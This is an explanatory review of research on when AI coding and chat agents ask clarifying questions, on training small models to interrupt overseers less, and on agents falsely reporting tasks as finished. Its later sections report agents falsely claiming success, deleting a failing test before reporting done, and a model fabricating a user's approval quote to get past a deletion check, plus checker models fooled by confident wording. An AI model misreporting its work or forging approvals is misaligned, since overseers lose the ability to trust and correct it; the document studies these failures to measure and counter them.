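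The models also went wrong in different ways. The GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task and otherwise went straight to work. On database tasks, at least about three quarters of their reasoning errors came from a wrong belief that they applied consistently. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were about an actual gap. Claude explored for much longer than the others, and sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. On software tasks it asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average number of gaps, but resolved only about a third of the gaps. Telling Claude to ask more questions there would probably have helped little, because it needed to ask about different things.

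Ranking these agents by fewest interventions would almost reverse their ranking by tasks solved. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.0 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5. A team that wanted fewer interruptions would choose GPT-5.3-Codex, even though Claude solved more than seven times as many tasks.

### How a plausible guess goes wrong

One of the planted gaps is in a database question about the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing. The task doesn't define "quick." Suppose the agent sees that most stops take between 20 and 30 seconds and decides that anything under 22 seconds is quick. The query runs without an error and returns 140. But the person who asked meant stops under 25 seconds, so the correct answer is 310.

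The number 140 looks as believable as 310, so neither the agent nor the person has reason to be suspicious. The agent can confirm that the query correctly counts stops under 22 seconds, and it can search for more data on how long stops took, but it can't learn from either what this person considers quick. One short question about the limit would have settled it. If the agent had happened to pick 25 seconds, an ordinary benchmark would have recorded a perfect result, with no sign that the agent had made the limit up.

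Instead of asking, an agent can give its answer and state the limit it chose, so that the person can correct it. HiL-Bench gives no credit for this because it scores only the questions and the final query. Stating the assumption may be better than interrupting someone when the answer is a harmless count that they will read carefully. It works less well if another program uses the number immediately.

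The recorded failures include some bolder guesses. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it used a column called "economic_resilience" to measure "stable economic conditions," even though the reference material stated that the column did not exist in the production database.

### Newer models and other software

Models have improved quickly since those tests. In a fuller set of results from the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks when it had to ask, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and it resolved 53% of the gaps instead of 25%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had much higher scores by early December 2026:

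| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 9.7 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |

Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first with 79.7. The leaderboard scores are comparable with each other but not with the earlier table, because the leaderboard doesn't label its score and lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3, while in the paper that model solved only 24% of all tasks. The margins of error, about 4 to 6 points, are small next to most of these gains. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Still, the claim that leading agents can't tell when to ask is based on results from early 2026.

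The software around the model also matters a great deal. HiL-Bench runs every model in the same research software, SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also ran HiL-Bench's tasks in coding products that people use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks using GPT-5.5, and Claude Code solved 3% using Claude Opus 4.7. Both products have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents hardly used it. The researchers think this was sometimes because the products strongly discourage questions once the agent has started implementing something.

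They then added a second question tool and instructions saying that the agent must ask questions or fail the task. Codex then asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. The same wording had little effect on Claude Code, which solved only 12% of tasks, or 15% with the best wording they found. Claude Code tended to infer answers from the existing code, and it did better when told that such inferences weren't good enough.

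### Other measurements of under-asking

In chat, where the user's message lacks needed information from the start, newer models had begun to ask for it far more often by 2025. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. A grading model started each response at 10 points and deducted points for faults such as asking about something less important than the missing piece. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%, which means they almost never asked. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

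The habit seems fragile, though. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, well above other models of its age, but its score fell with almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that users don't always want a model that scores high. Someone who knows their request is ambiguous may prefer a good guess right away to a round of questions.

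Chat models had become very willing to ask questions in 2025, while coding agents resolved few gaps in early 2026. The tests differ in many ways, but I don't think the results contradict each other, because a gap in a single chat message is easier to notice than one that emerges after an hour of work.

The HiL-Bench test without database access supports the same conclusion, since Claude found few of the gaps from the task description alone. Coding agents also often work under instructions that discourage questions, while the chat models had no such instructions.

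*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures the same weakness with pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always asks fails every pair. HiL-Bench can't make this comparison because all of its tasks contain gaps. Across 17 models and 263 pairs, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Depending on the model, agents got both versions right in 34% to 69% of the pairs with a missing detail and 19% to 53% of the pairs with an ambiguous request. Refusals and questions count equally, so the results show whether an agent stopped, but not whether it asked a useful question.

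Some models have the opposite problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, subtracts points for long exchanges.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before replying, did better than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user wanted, but it took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. Rewarding agents for asking questions without penalizing the extra turns would therefore lead them to ask too many.

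### What questions do to the people who answer them

The November 2026 experiment found little sign that questions burden users, which is the obvious objection to asking more of them. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions before responding. Only 17% of these participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and they rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. This is weak evidence about heavy use, because two quick questions in a paid study are much easier to bear than a dozen from an agent that interrupts other work.

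The more worrying result concerns what people did afterward. Each participant saw one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement.

| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |

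People were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally, respected the reply, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a part they had discussed, and 43% when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that a part was settled once the assistant had followed their preference.

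The questions mostly made people more accepting of all answers, rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for wrong ones. The experiment also fixed the number of wrong answers in advance, whereas useful questions should reduce it. At these acceptance rates, people would accept fewer wrong answers overall if the questions prevented more than a quarter of the errors. A question about the pit stops would prevent nearly all of them, but a question about a gap that the agent would have guessed correctly anyway would prevent hardly any, and people would still check less.

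The experiment also shows how an intervention count can mislead. When the assistant asked questions first, the share of its answers that led to a follow-up request fell by 14 percentage points, but every task included two more questions. A team that counted both the requests and the questions as interventions would conclude that asking had made the assistant much more demanding, even though its users were more satisfied.

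### What causes the guessing

HiL-Bench, HumanAgencyBench and AgentAbstain show that models often guess when they should ask, but they do not isolate the cause. None compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded guessing. An agent might guess because training rewarded guessing over asking, because its instructions discourage questions, because it is overconfident, or because it never notices that information is missing.

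The evidence is strongest for instructions as a cause. On the same tasks with the same model, Codex solved about seven times as many after its instructions changed, although the added question tool may account for part of the gain. The evidence for training is weaker because it shows that training can fix the problem, but not that training caused it. Zhang and colleagues got small models to ask more sensibly by changing the preference labels, and Trinh and colleagues improved a larger model's questions by rewarding good ones.

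The right fix depends on why an agent guesses instead of asking. Removing a penalty on questions helps an agent that detects its own uncertainty but has learned not to ask about it. This does nothing for an agent that treats 22 seconds as the obvious meaning of "quick," because it hasn't detected any ambiguity.

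## An experiment in training models to need fewer interventions

Unlike the coding agents in HiL-Bench, which asked too few questions, some small open models ask far too many, so it is reasonable to want them to interrupt people less. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried several ways of reducing interruptions on five models and counted how many useful questions each method removed.

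### The same request, clear and ambiguous

The agent manages a workspace with three items, such as drafts addressed to different people. It receives a one-line request like "Ship the Sam draft now" and either acts on one item or asks a single question. Every request comes in two versions with identical wording but different items. In one version only one draft fits the request, so the agent should ship it, while in the other more than one fits, so it should ask. The agent can tell the versions apart only by looking at the items, and an agent that always asks or always acts gets half of them wrong.

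Before any treatment, Qwen2.5-3B, gemma-2-2b, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B asked a question on 84 to 90% of the clear requests, and Phi-4 did on 36%. The researchers chose these five models because they were the only ones of 13 candidates that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, so the rates don't show how common needless questions are among models in general. Of the other eight, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked about anything, and three couldn't keep to the reply format.

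A fixed rule takes the place of the human supervisor. The rule is given the item each request refers to, flags needless questions and any action taken on an ambiguous request, and supplies the correct reply. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the answers. Agreement with the rule was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule seems a fair substitute for a person here, though with only three items, people have little to disagree about.

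### Counting the overseer's work

The study scores a model by the burden it places on a simulated overseer, who watches only some of the episodes:

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N} \qquad \text{IRR} = \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, $W$ is the number the overseer watched, and $I$ is the number of interventions in the watched episodes. The Intervention Reduction Rate (IRR) is the share of the burden that a treatment removes. After an intervention, the overseer always watches the next episode. Each watched episode without a failure then lowers the chance of watching by about 10 percentage points, to a minimum of 5%.

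In one run with Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, for a burden of $(61 + 20)/200 = 0.405$. After training, the burden was 0.29, so the IRR was 28%. Phi-4's failures fell by 64%, from 28 to 10. The burden fell less because most of it came from watching, which declines slowly as the overseer regains trust.

Of the 28 original failures, 18 happened while nobody was watching and carried no penalty. Ignoring unobserved failures is realistic for measuring a supervisor's workload, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm, especially since an agent that seems reliable gets less attention. The score is also noisy. When the researchers reran the overseer 1,000 times on the same Qwen episodes, changing only the random choice of what to watch, the IRR ranged from 45% to 95%. They therefore also report total failures.

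A needless question adds 2 points to the burden, the same as acting on an ambiguous request. If a needed question adds none, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50% sure the request is clear. That is a low confidence threshold for acting when the agent sends documents to people.

Zavattari and colleagues keep these prices but add a separate limit. On the roughly 100 ambiguous requests, the number of legitimate questions a treated model asks may fall by no more than 10. This limit is meant to catch models that stop asking when they should, including those that never ask. A treatment also has to halve interventions, reach an IRR of at least 50%, and lower the model's score on a general ability test by no more than 5 points. The researchers fixed all four conditions before the runs.

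### Training on the overseer's corrections

Both training methods use the same examples. Where the rule intervened, the model learns to give the corrected reply, which for these models usually means acting instead of asking. Otherwise, the model learns to repeat its own reply, so the examples include legitimate questions that it should keep asking. Neither method penalizes questions or directly rewards a low burden, and the researchers consider burden only when they evaluate the result.

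The methods differ in how much of the model they can change. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and all-layer training adds small adjustable parts to every layer. The narrow edit adds them only around the layers where the choice between asking and acting seems to happen. On Qwen, the narrow edit covers 8 of 36 layers and has 3.3 million adjustable numbers, compared with 15 million for all-layer training.

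To find those layers, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a layer's internal activity whether the model was about to ask a question. They then shifted the activity along the direction the probe found, just before the model replied. At the best layer, this turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Shifting the activity in a random direction at the same layer changed none. The random shifts were smaller, which weakens the comparison, but a smaller shift along the probe's direction still turned 12 to 20% of needless questions into actions on four models and 75% on Phi-4.

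The table shows how the methods did against the four conditions. Each run repeated the whole process with fresh data.

| Model | Narrow edit | All-layer training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed all 3 runs | Failed all 3: lost 14, 11 and 12 legitimate questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run: never asked again | Passed its only run: gained 11 legitimate questions |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3: lost 15, 12 and 12 legitimate questions | Passed all 3 |
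| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3: lost 51, 92 and 81 legitimate questions | Passed 2 of 3: lost 15 legitimate questions in the other |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3: burden fell too little in the others | Passed all 3 |

All-layer training cut Qwen's burden by 78 to 86% but exceeded the limit on lost questions by one to four questions. The narrow edit cut the burden by 84 to 86% and stayed within the limit. Because all-layer training missed the limit by so little, the difference between the two is smaller than "passed" and "failed" suggest. When the researchers retrained the narrow edit twice more with different random starting points, it passed both times, but once it lost as many questions as the limit allowed.

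On the other models, all-layer training was usually safer, and nine of its ten runs passed. OLMo-3's narrow edit met every condition except the limit on lost questions, so its failure also didn't show in the burden score. Phi-4's results were close to the pass marks on both sides. Its three narrow edits cut the burden by 28%, 49.5% and 72%, and the 49.5% run also lost one more question than the limit allowed.

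After all-layer training, Qwen also began to repeat questions, which the original model never did. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, it asked a legitimate question, got the answer and asked again. Three untreated models had earlier done the same in 45 to 67% of episodes, and the researchers had planned to study it. The behavior disappeared in both models they retested once the software showed the agent its own previous question. Retraining the models to fix that would have been a waste and might have taught them never to ask a second question, even when they needed to.

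### Would the burden score have exposed the collapse?

Zavattari and colleagues don't report burden scores for the models that collapsed, but the scores can be roughly estimated from the overseer's rules. The gemma model that never asks handles all 100 clear requests correctly and fails on all 100 ambiguous ones. When half of all episodes fail, the overseer's burden is about 1.7. Gemma's burden before training was 1.8, so its IRR would be around 5%, far below the required 50%. The burden score would probably have revealed this collapse without a separate limit.

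That is only because half of the test requests were ambiguous. Suppose instead that 20 of 200 requests are ambiguous and, for simplicity, that the overseer watches every episode. A model that questions 90% of the clear requests makes 162 needless interruptions, for a burden of $(200 + 324)/200 = 2.62$. If it then stops asking questions, it fails only on the 20 ambiguous requests, and the burden falls to 1.2. Interventions drop by 88% and the IRR is 54%, so the model passes both conditions based on the overseer's work even though it no longer asks any legitimate questions.

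Partial losses are harder to detect, even in the balanced test. In the run where Nemo lost 51 legitimate questions, handling the clear requests correctly would have cut its burden by about half, which is near the pass mark. The limit on lost questions doesn't depend on how common ambiguous requests are, as long as the test contains enough of them to count.

The limit has its own weakness, because the rule allows any question about an ambiguous request, even a bad question. The annotators noticed that some questions offered the user an option that didn't exist, and a model could ask many more of these without losing points.

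### Why "never ask" is easier to learn

To find out why the narrow edit ruined gemma, the researchers repeated it with different numbers of layers. With three layers, gemma couldn't learn the corrections at all. With 8 to 12, it learned to act on clear requests but also acted on ambiguous ones. It acted on clear requests and kept asking about ambiguous ones only when the edit covered 18 of its 26 layers.

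Zavattari and colleagues conclude that a model needs less capacity to learn a correction than to learn when it applies. A single change, always acting, satisfies nearly all the corrections. Acting only when exactly one item fits also requires the model to use what it has worked out about the items, and a small adjustment may not have enough capacity for that. If the model can learn only the first rule, it stops asking altogether.

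The models did have information about whether a request was ambiguous. A second probe, trained to read this from their internal activity, marked the request as clear on the four models that asked most, even when the model went on to ask about it. Shifting the activity toward "clear" on Qwen and gemma removed at most one needless question out of 74 or 76. A better sense of ambiguity would probably not have helped these models, since their choice to ask didn't seem to depend on it. But it might help Phi-4, whose needless questions came mostly on requests that its internal state marked as closer to ambiguous.

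Other work has found similar gaps between what a model represents and what it does. In three cases described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them, which is the reverse of needless asking.

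The capacity explanation fits gemma well, but developers can't use it to predict which models are at risk. Qwen kept its legitimate questions with 8 layers, while OLMo-3 lost too many of its own, also with 8. The researchers wrote down a rule for predicting the outcome from the model's internal geometry, but it failed on OLMo-3, the first new model they tried. They revised it to use the depth of the deciding layers, and both versions were wrong about Phi-4. They then stopped, as they had agreed beforehand, instead of fitting a third rule to five models. For now, a developer can find out only by training the model and counting the legitimate questions it loses.

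Teaching a model to ask only when a request is ambiguous isn't always hard, though. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate an ideal questioner in a shopping dialogue. The trained model asked a question for every ambiguous request and for none of the clear ones. The two kinds of request were easy to tell apart, because the prompt listed one candidate object for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also had nearly 30,000 training dialogues, while Zavattari and colleagues collected 300 pairs of requests per run.

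### Stepping in only on needless questions

The two probes together also allow a treatment that doesn't change the model's weights. Just before each reply, the software checks whether one probe marks the request as clear while the other predicts a question. If so, it shifts the model's internal activity once toward acting. Otherwise the model replies as usual, so it can normally still ask a legitimate question.

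On Qwen, this steering reduced interventions on watched episodes from 67 to 9, 65 to 0 and 72 to 2 in the three runs. Total failures, watched or not, fell by 74 to 83%. The model lost only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions per run. In a separate test, the independent annotator judged episodes without knowing whether they came from before or after steering, and found 81% fewer interventions after it. By the rule's count, the drop on the same episodes was 87%. Agreement between the annotator and the rule was 0.92, up from 0.79 before the annotator corrected three typing errors.

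The figures for one Qwen run show how misleading a ranking by burden can be:

| Treatment | Burden afterward | Legitimate questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer training | 0.205 | 14 |
| Narrow edit | 0.225 | 10 or fewer |
| Steering | 0.385 | 2 to 4 |

A team that looked only at burden would pick all-layer training, which lost the most legitimate questions. Steering leaves more needless questions in place, so whether it is the best choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a needless question is as bad as acting on an ambiguous request, the lower burden of all-layer training may be worth having. Steering is clearly better if acting on an ambiguous request is much worse.

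Steering also worked on gemma, where it cut the burden by 63%. A different steering direction, taken from the contrast between instructions to always ask and instructions to never ask, cut it by 89%. The researchers conclude that the check on when to steer matters more than the exact direction. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API usually can't use it. An input written to cause an error in the ambiguity probe could also make the agent act on a request it should have asked about.

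### Telling the model not to ask needlessly

The simplest treatment was a sentence in the standing instructions telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions. Interventions rose in all three runs, from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. Perhaps the sentence draws attention to asking, as any mention of waiting seemed to do in experiments by You and colleagues with an expert available to consult.

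Larger models respond more predictably, but they can overreact. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on data-science tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version, and allowed one question per task. Some ambiguous versions left out which column to predict, and others left out how the result would be scored. A prompt that encouraged questions led to many needless ones on the clear tasks, often about style. A prompt that discouraged questions reduced these, but GPT-5.4 then asked no questions on the tasks that lacked a scoring method.

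With the same discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost perfectly on the tasks with an unclear column, asking on 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the clear ones. But Stoisser and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that worked well on both kinds of gap. A developer who tests an instruction on one kind can't assume that it will work on another.

### How far the results carry

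The five models are small, and larger ones seem to ask needlessly much less often. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models that worked with software tools asked an unnecessary question on 2.6 to 17.3% of clear tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often. On ambiguous tasks, the same models made changes before asking in 39% of runs. Pushing agents like these to ask less in general would reduce unnecessary questions, but it could worsen the larger problem of acting before asking. However, *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which also uses matched pairs, found models that could recognize when they needed to ask or to repair a requirement but also did so when they could simply have acted.

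Small models also differ in the kinds of needless questions they ask. Before training, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model asked a question in 52% of the dialogues that needed none, but most of these questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else. It also asked nothing in response to 74% of the ambiguous requests. The model would have a high intervention count even though it hardly ever asked which object the user meant.

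The setting is also much simpler than real work. Each request is one line long, the answer is always visible in a list of three items, and the rule always has access to what the user meant. Real supervisors sometimes interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds or want to finish the job themselves, so training on a log of their interruptions could teach the agent to avoid behavior that was never wrong. Zavattari and colleagues leave real logs to future work.

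## Reporting a task as finished too early

An agent can also avoid interventions by reporting that it has finished a task when it hasn't, which is called premature completion. Suppose the expense agent files four of five receipts, can't read the fifth, and reports that the claim is complete. The run ends without the agent asking the employee about the fifth receipt. Weeks later, the employee notices that the payment is too small and files the last receipt by hand.

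An intervention rate usually covers only the run, so it omits later corrections, which in software might be a reopened ticket, a reverted change or a new session. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions that users agreed to share, therefore also tracks how much of an agent's code survives into the versions users save. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the figure as 44% in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Users discard code for many reasons, including changing their minds, so the other 56% isn't all faulty. But if interventions and code survival both fall, users may be making their corrections later.

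*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured some of this later work in 286 cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the problem. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of agent time (median 5.6), not counting the time users spent reading and typing. A question beforehand would have taken one turn, though in many of these cases the agent needed to check its work rather than ask.

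### Four kinds of premature completion

An agent may stop too early because it wrongly judges the task complete. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping when the last output doesn't yet meet the task's end requirements. *SHIELDA* (2025), a taxonomy of failures in agent workflows, describes a team of agents that halted after producing a design, so the agents that were supposed to build or test it never started.

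An agent may also do the work but not verify it. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup, tested it with a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start. The plugin hung again the first time the user tried it. Even if the repair had worked, the agent would not have had good grounds for the assurance.

In other cases the agent detects that it is stuck and submits its work anyway. Asking a human would prevent this kind of premature completion more often than other kinds, because the agent has already noticed the problem.

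Finally, an agent may falsely state that its work passed a check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a deletion that required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 got past the check by supplying a quotation of approval that the user had never written. A log of approvals would wrongly show that the user had approved the deletion. Workarounds of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

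### When a false report pays

Suppose an agent is stuck and can either ask for help or report that it has finished. A false report earns $R$ if people accept it and costs $K$ if they catch it, which happens with probability $v$. Asking leads to success with probability $s$, which also earns $R$, but the question carries a penalty $m$. The false report has the higher expected score when

$$(1-v)R - vK > sR - m$$

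Suppose $R = 1$, $K = 0$, $v = 0.3$ and $s = 0.9$. The false report is worth 0.7. With no penalty for asking, asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask. With a penalty of 0.25, asking is worth only 0.65, less than the false report. The two are worth the same at a penalty of 0.2.

The table shows how that switching point moves with other illustrative values, keeping $R = 1$ and $s = 0.9$.

| Chance of catching a false report | Cost to the agent if caught | A false report pays if the penalty on asking is above |
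|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | No penalty needed |
| 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.1 |

If people catch only 5% of false reports, falsely reporting a task as finished earns more reward on average than reporting honestly, even when there is no penalty for asking questions. A developer who finds false reports therefore can't conclude that a penalty on questions produced them. The agent doesn't need to calculate these rewards, since training reinforces whichever behavior scored better.

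### Submitting while stuck

Trinh and colleagues report that in nine of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 alignment failures (45%) on HiL-Bench, their test with planted information gaps, the agent recognized that it was stuck and submitted anyway. All nine were on database tasks. "Alignment failure" here means that the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up to complete the task. The same analysis labeled 97 of Claude's failures as errors of logic and 40 as errors in using tools. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked random samples.

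Those nine runs also came from the condition without a question tool, so Claude couldn't have asked. They show that it submitted work it knew to be inadequate, but not that it preferred this to asking. With the tool, Claude submitted such work in 8 of 20 runs (40%), one fewer than without it. The sample leaves out any runs in which a question led to success.

Other models did this too. With the question tool available, the same label applied to 12 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 34 alignment failures, 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 35 and 6 of GPT-5.4's 21. Only Claude explicitly called a task infeasible, and it sometimes then submitted an empty result. An empty result fails the benchmark, but it at least alerts the user, unlike a plausible wrong number.

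The software around the model also affects this behavior. In Trinh and colleagues' later tests, GPT-5.5 often submitted work despite visible errors when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. When it ran in the research software SWE-agent, it checked its work far less.

### How often agents falsely report success

Published estimates of how often agents report a task as finished too early range from under 1% to about 80%, mainly because researchers count different things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for severe cases in real coding sessions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the files they had opened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs in which the agent had failed.

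| Source | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real coding sessions | 37% had at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Zhang | 8,600 real coding sessions | About 2% severely misrepresented success |
| Tosato | File reviews by 12 models | 68% of runs skipped files, and 80% of those had misleading reports |
| Advani | 1,730 failed runs by 8 models | 36% claimed success |
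| Anthropic | Training episodes, same environments for each model | Report contradicted actions in 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 |

The 37% and the 2% come partly from the same collection of sessions. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the records, including small ones. In a separate sample of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one, an agent did merge some changes and pass 225 tests, but it then sent the result to the wrong repository instead of delivering it as the user had asked, and reported "Done."

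Tosato tested eight commercial models in their own command-line products and four open-weight models in shared software. A report counted as misleading if it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. Combining the two percentages shows that about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files read, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

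Among the models Advani tested, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. About 6% of all 9,876 runs, including successful ones, were failures reported as successes. Advani also examined older coding agents on personal-app tasks, where they claimed success in 76% of the failures for which they gave an explicit status report. The rate was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, so giving up on difficult work can't be the whole explanation.

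Agents can also claim success before they have achieved anything. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Depending on the model, 65 to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Correct reports usually came within two steps of reaching the goal.

Anthropic's low rates come from a classifier that flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it probably misses many milder cases. The comparison between models is more informative and suggests improvement. In a separate audit with about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false completion claims than earlier models. However, it was less honest under pressure and more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low.

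Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 problems that users had objected to, 23% of which involved inaccurate reports by the agent. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of problems per user turn fell, so agents may have misreported their work less often. The analysis can't include false reports that users never noticed. Where the conversation showed a problem of any kind being resolved, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases.

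### Tests and completion checklists

The most direct countermeasure is to test the result without relying on the agent's report. In Advani's telecom tasks, a simulated user could check whether the agent's changes had worked, and false successes made up only 3% of failures. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the system, they made up 45% and 48% of failures. This fits the payoff calculation, since a false report is worth less when someone is likely to catch it. But telecom was the only domain where the user could check in this way, and it had 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could explain the gap.

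A test also covers only what its author thought to include. The 225 passing tests didn't check whether the code had reached the right repository. Agents can tamper with tests too. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent deleted a failing test it was supposed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. A developer should keep a copy of the important tests where the agent can't edit them, and test the delivered result as well as the code.

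Completion checklists help when an agent stops because it misunderstands what "finished" means. *SHIELDA* recommends explicit completion criteria for the whole goal, with escalation if completion is still unclear. For the expense agent, a criterion might be that every receipt has either a filed claim or an open question. The agent can then honestly finish its turn while some receipts are still unresolved.

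Strict checklists can do more harm than the problem they address. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), one setup stopped a run if the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Many of the stopped agents had not claimed anything false, and the check typically stopped them while they were still clarifying the task.

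### A separate checking agent

A second AI system can compare the agent's report with the record of what the agent did. Advani tried this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving them a checklist or the full task specification barely helped. They seemed to take confident closing language as evidence of success.

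The same judges also rated runs that ended in an honest admission of failure as less complete than runs that ended in a false claim. If a developer used such a judge to score an agent in training, the agent would score higher by lying than by admitting failure. When each method flagged 10% of runs for review, a simple classifier based on word patterns found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and rewriting honest messages in a confident style fooled it in roughly 20–25% of cases.

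Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When asked only to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. Their tool, FaithDetector, has the same model compare each claim with the work records, using a list of common faults as a guide. It caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The newer model and the claim-by-claim comparison probably both help, though coding sessions may also leave clearer records than customer-service conversations.

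These figures don't show how reliable a checker would be if agents were trained against it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions of tool output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy didn't.

### Rewarding honest reports of partial work

Developers can also give some credit for an accurate report of unfinished work. Let $h$ be that credit. An honest report beats a false one when

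$$h > (1-v)R - vK$$

In the earlier example, $h$ would have to exceed 0.7. But an agent with a 60% chance of finishing the task properly would then score higher by stopping and reporting partial work. If the agent loses 1 point for a caught lie, the required credit drops to 0.4. If a checker catches 87% of false reports, it drops to 0.13 even without that penalty. Credit for honesty therefore works best alongside reliable checks, because a small credit is then enough and the agent still has a good reason to finish.

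Asking for an honest account may help even without training. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude models disclosed their shortcuts when asked for a final report but rarely mentioned them unprompted.

### Instructions to keep going

An instruction to keep going, such as OpenAI's "extremely biased for action," should help an agent that stops after four receipts when it could easily file the fifth. But the instruction also discourages the agent from asking questions and honestly reporting partial work. If the agent can't read the fifth receipt and treats the instruction as absolute, it can keep searching, guess the amount or falsely report that it has finished.

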